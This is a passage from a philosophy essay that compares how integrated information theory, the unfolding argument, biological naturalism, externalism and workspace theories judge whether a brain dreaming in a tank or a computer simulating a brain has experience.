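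In a larger network, many overlapping groups of parts have some integrated information. Only a group with more integrated information than any group it overlaps has an experience. The theory's defenders call such a group a complex. A second quantity, capital Φ, is the sum of what the parts and combinations of parts inside the complex contribute. Φ measures how much experience the complex has, and the structure of these contributions determines what the experience is like.

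On this theory, the woman's dream should continue in the tank. Marshall and colleagues treat vivid dreams in REM sleep as a sign that the brain can stay integrated without sensory input or movement. They attribute the loss of experience in deep sleep to slow waves, which reduce that integration. Surgically disconnected hemispheres also have slow waves, which would suggest that little experience remains in them.

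The theory also provides a test, which Cosmelli and Thompson said was missing, for whether the life support is part of what has the experience. The pump is part of it only if the brain and pump together have more integrated information than any overlapping group of parts. That seems unlikely, because billions of neurons affect one another directly, whereas the pump affects them through a few pipes. Her heart was probably not part of it either. Defenders of the theory expect what has the experience to lie mainly at the back of the cortex. If they are right, most of her brain also only supports the dream.

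Under this test, she would stop being a separate subject if engineers connected her brain so closely to a machine that the two together had more integrated information than her brain alone, even if her neurons behaved as before. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, accept that whether a system has an experience depends partly on the matter around it. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that this dependence conflicts with the idea that experience is intrinsic. A viewer looking at a screen would make no such difference, because the viewer and the machine would hardly affect each other.

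### A small system and the computer that simulates it

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a computer simulating a system of four units, P, Q, R and S, each either on or off. The computer itself had 117 units, arranged like a very basic version of an ordinary stored-program machine.

In the computer that Marshall and colleagues describe, four units store the current states of P, Q, R and S. Other units store a table that gives the next state for every possible state of the four. A selecting circuit finds the entry for the current state, and a clock holds it back until it is time to replace the old state. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the original system, but it follows the original's sequence of states for as long as it runs.

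The four original units form a single complex with many internal relations and a high Φ for such a small system. The computer as a whole has a φs of 0, because dividing it loses no integrated information. It breaks into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Treating whole registers or gates as single units doesn't make it match the original either.

The team then programmed the computer to simulate a different four-unit system. The two simulated systems had quite different causal structures, but the computer's fragments were much the same for both. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experiences. A bigger computer of the same design wouldn't help, because it would still pass its information through a few narrow channels.

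Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain with a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. The computer itself is as real as a brain, they add, so whether it has experience depends on the causal structure of its circuits. Unlike Lerchner, they don't need to argue that computation requires an interpreter, because they can accept that the program is really running in the sealed building and still deny that this is enough for experience.

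*AI and Consciousness* says that integrated information theory may attribute consciousness to machines even more readily than its rivals do, since it implies that some systems are already slightly conscious. This is compatible with the result about the 117-unit computer, because its 24 fragments each have a little Φ. But none of them would feel the simulated woman's toothache, since any tiny experience a memory register had would be much the same if the computer were simulating a storm.

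According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay by defenders of the theory, only things with experience exist in the fullest sense, and a computer as a whole exists only for us, as a useful collection of "ontological dust". On this account, when the last human dies, nobody is left for whom the circuits in the sealed building make up one computer. But the death doesn't end any experience in the machine, because the computer as a whole never had any.

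According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain made of silicon would be as conscious as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to ours. The man whose neurons surgeons replace with chips might therefore keep his experiences while each chip acts directly on its neighbours, but lose them if a single processor did the work of all the chips. Marshall and colleagues haven't yet determined what the theory implies about neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate the brain's parallel organisation.

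### How far to trust the calculation

Findlay and colleagues calculated what the theory implies but did not test whether it is true, and the calculation would be much harder for a real machine or brain. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. The formulas need the probability of each next state given only the present one. When researchers model a brain at the usual levels of detail, its next state also depends on earlier states, so those probabilities have no unique value and Φ is undefined. The 117-unit computer avoids this problem because its makers stipulated that its units have no smaller parts and no hidden memory.

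The perturbational complexity index is integrated information theory's best-known practical success, but Barrett and colleagues call it a proxy for Φ, not an approximation of it. They compare it with using a country's gross domestic product to judge its standard of living. Defenders of the theory may be right that a dreaming brain has high Φ and an ordinary computer doesn't, but they infer this from how the two are built, and nobody has measured it.

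Some researchers accept only a "weak" version of the theory, in which integration and variety help explain differences between states such as waking and deep sleep. This version fits the evidence from magnetic pulses just as well, without claiming that all experience is causal structure. It gives some reason to expect dreams in the tank, and no clear reason to rule out experience in the sealed building.

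The strong version has consequences that many people find hard to believe. Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large, idle grid of identical logic gates, each connected only to its neighbours, could have a higher Φ than a brain. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid's experience would be minimal, something like an empty space in which nothing changes. That makes the result less alarming, but an idle grid in the sealed building would still have more experience than the computer simulating a person.

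The grid has a high Φ because its inactive parts count. Marshall and colleagues predict that silent neurons contribute to an experience as long as they could fire, and stop contributing if something prevents them from firing. Maudlin found this kind of view incredible in his thought experiment about a piece of metal hung between gears that never moved. He was arguing against computational functionalism, but his argument is also a problem for integrated information theory.

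### Unfolding a brain

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) objects that no experiment could support integrated information theory. In a recurrent network, signals can return to parts they have already passed through, whereas in a feedforward network they only move ahead. Suppose a recurrent network sends a signal round a loop three times before answering. An engineer can instead build three copies of the loop's parts in a row and pass the signal along them. The new network gives the same answers, but its φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, is 0 because later parts never affect earlier ones.

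Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that are based on people's reports.
2. For every recurrent network, there is a feedforward network with the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart without examining their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't decide in advance which brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to discover.

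An unfolded brain would therefore describe the sound of rain, report its dreams and pass every test just as an ordinary brain would. If it is conscious, integrated information theory is false. If the theory's defenders insist that it isn't conscious, Doerig and colleagues argue, their claim is outside science because no result could count against it.

Conversely, an engineer could insert a device with very high φ into a feedforward network and cancel its effect on the output. She could even insert a network whose structure, according to the theory, is the experience of smelling ham. The whole system would then smell ham while reporting that it saw a cat.

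Defenders accept that such systems are possible. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks that respond identically and go through equivalent sequences of states but have different causal structures. It concludes that the networks don't have the same experiences.

In Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun's *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (2020), the theory's defenders argue that their critics assume a behaviourist or functionalist view of the mind. According to the summary in *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), the defenders build theories from conscious experience itself. They also think it fair to use what we know about the inside of a person when comparing them with an unfamiliar system that behaves the same way.

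Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that this defence undermines itself. If experience can vary while everything a person says stays the same, then experience has no influence on what she says. Her reports about it then can't be trusted, but the theory is built on those reports. *Only what exists can cause* takes the opposite view, that only experiences truly cause anything. But that view depends on the theory's own account of causation, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the theory.

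The fourth premise is the easiest to question, because researchers can begin with reports, find the brain activity that goes with them, and then use that activity as evidence when no report is available. Doerig and colleagues would answer that unfolded brains would have led researchers to a different pattern of activity. But most other theories face a similar problem. A silicon duplicate of the woman would give the same reports whether experience depends on living tissue or only on function, so reports can't settle that dispute either. The argument gives good reason to doubt that behavioural tests will ever confirm what the theory implies about the sealed building, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

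Output is even less helpful for judging the brain in the tank. A dreaming brain with no nerves to the outside produces no output, and neither does a jar of salt water, so telling them apart requires looking inside.

Doerig and colleagues think that workspace and higher-order theories escape the argument, since a feedforward network could also make information widely available. They add that a workspace theorist who insists on recurrence for its own sake faces the same objection as Tononi. Other functionalists do think a system's internal workings matter. Kanai and Ma first defined a system's functional states by how it would respond to every possible series of inputs, which made an unfolded network equivalent to the original. They now think that definition was incomplete, and their newer one also includes how disturbing each internal mechanism would change the others. A functionalist can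 therefore deny that an unfolded brain has our experiences and still accept that a detailed simulation does.

### Living tissue

Biological naturalists have a different reason for denying that the simulation has experience. Searle named the view, and Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, connects it with how living things keep themselves alive. Engineers can move a program between computers because they keep software separate from hardware, but a brain has no such clean division. When a neuron fires, its chemistry and connections change, and it has to keep itself alive at the same time. Seth also thinks the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and that emotions and the feeling of being alive arise from this regulation.

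A simulated brain has no metabolism, so this view counts against experience in the sealed building. The tank is harder to judge because the woman's neurons are alive but the body her brain regulated is gone. If living neurons are enough, the pump can keep her dreaming. If experience also requires a brain that keeps a body alive, the answer depends on whether the tank responds to her brain as a body would.

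In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) bases a similar view on brains' electrical activity. Besides the spikes neurons send one another, brains have slower, large-scale oscillations, in which ions move rhythmically across cell membranes without causing a spike. In a picture he takes from the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, the oscillations affect when neurons fire, and the firing affects the oscillations. A neuron that fires slightly later may join a different group of active neurons.

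A computer could store a number for the voltage at each point in a brain and update all the numbers quickly. Godfrey-Smith says the computer would represent the brain's electrical oscillations but would not have them itself. A dreaming brain in a tank would still have them, so his reason for doubting that the simulation has experience doesn't apply to the brain.

Godfrey-Smith also uses timing to object to Chalmers's argument about gradually replacing neurons with chips. The argument depends on nothing changing, but no chip would match a neuron exactly, so each replacement would alter what happens in the brain and how the person behaves, if only by a millisecond or a millimetre. This is a fair objection to the idea of a perfect duplicate, but natural neurons also vary slightly, and nobody expects a millisecond's difference to end an experience. Godfrey-Smith thinks it might change the experience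 slightly, and that many such changes could add up. He doesn't claim to have shown that experience can't exist in other materials, only that we lack a good reason to think it can.

In 2025 Ned Block asked whether experience depends on the biological mechanisms in the brain or only on the roles they play. For example, one neuron excites another by releasing a chemical that lets charged particles into it. This mechanism has the role of making the second neuron more likely to fire, and a chip could play the same role by a different mechanism. If the role is enough, a machine could have our experiences, but if the mechanism matters, it might behave exactly as we do and feel nothing. People who answer Block's question differently will disagree about the simulation in the sealed building but not about the brain in the tank, since a removed brain keeps both the mechanisms and their roles, and for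 Block the pump only has to keep it active.

A functionalist can ask why a mechanism should matter apart from its effects on the rest of the brain. If the oscillations matter because they alter the timing of neural firing, a program can calculate those changes. Biological naturalists who think the oscillations matter in themselves need to explain why. Kanai and Ma allow that experience might depend on electromagnetic fields or metabolism, in which case a digital simulation could lack experience.

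### Loops through the body

Bayne and colleagues expect most externalists to deny that a fully isolated brain could be conscious, and say that finding a conscious one would challenge externalism. But externalists disagree about dreams. O'Regan and Noë conceded that a dreamer's brain activity is enough to produce her dream, whereas Cosmelli and Thompson would also require equipment that performed many of a body's functions.

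Externalists' verdict on the computer should depend on what else it simulates. A program that simulated only a brain would lack the loop through the body and surroundings. If it also simulated legs, a street and the feeling of the pavement, an externalist who was a functionalist about the loop could accept that the simulated woman had experiences. That externalist could consistently think that the brain in the tank had stopped dreaming while the simulated woman experienced her walk. Integrated information theory implies the reverse. An externalist who thinks the loop has to pass through a living body would deny that either the brain or the simulated woman had experiences.

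### The answers compared

The table assumes that the dreaming brain's activity continues unchanged and that the computer is of a conventional design.

| Theory | Brain in the tank | Simulated brain in the sealed building | Where the experience is | What defenders disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Dreams, if information about the dream still reaches many areas | Has experience, if the program broadcasts information in the same way | In a pattern of sharing across the system | Whether the hardware itself must be recurrent |
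| Higher-order theories | Dreams, if the brain still represents its own states | Has experience, if the program represents its own states | In the pattern that links a state with the representation of it | What kind of representation is needed |
| Integrated information theory | Dreams, to the degree that it is integrated | Only tiny experiences unrelated to the simulation | In a causal structure, probably at the back of the cortex | Whether the theory applies to everything or only helps to explain brains |
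| Biological naturalism | Probably dreams, if living neurons are enough | No experience | In living tissue | Whether the brain also has to regulate a body |
| Externalism | Dreams only if the tank does enough of a body's work, though some think a brain is enough for dreams | None for a brain alone, but possible with a simulated body and world | In a loop through the body and surroundings | Whether dreams need the loop, and whether it can be simulated |
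| Intrinsic computational functionalism | Dreams, if the relevant organisation continues | Has experience, if the machine has the same organisation | In a causal pattern, wherever hardware carries it out | Which level of organisation matters |

None of these theories makes experience depend on being watched. An externalist might still think the last human's death mattered if that human was an engineer who had talked with the simulated woman every day through a microphone. The engineer would have been part of the woman's surroundings, and the engineer's death would have ended an interaction that supported some of the woman's experiences. But the engineer would have mattered because she answered, so a machine that answered in the same way could have replaced her.

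The theories also differ on where to look for an experience. A biological naturalist would look for the woman's dream in the cells in the tank, while a defender of integrated information theory would look in the group of cells with the most integrated information, which might occupy only part of her brain. Barrett and colleagues write that every experience belongs to a particular region of space and stretch of time, and that no two such regions overlap.

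For a workspace theorist, the simulated woman's toothache would be somewhere in the sealed building, but its location might change. The computer could move the numbers representing her tooth and thoughts between memory chips many times a second, or divide them between two rooms. Her pain would continue as long as the numbers kept affecting one another in the same way, and she would always feel it in her tooth.
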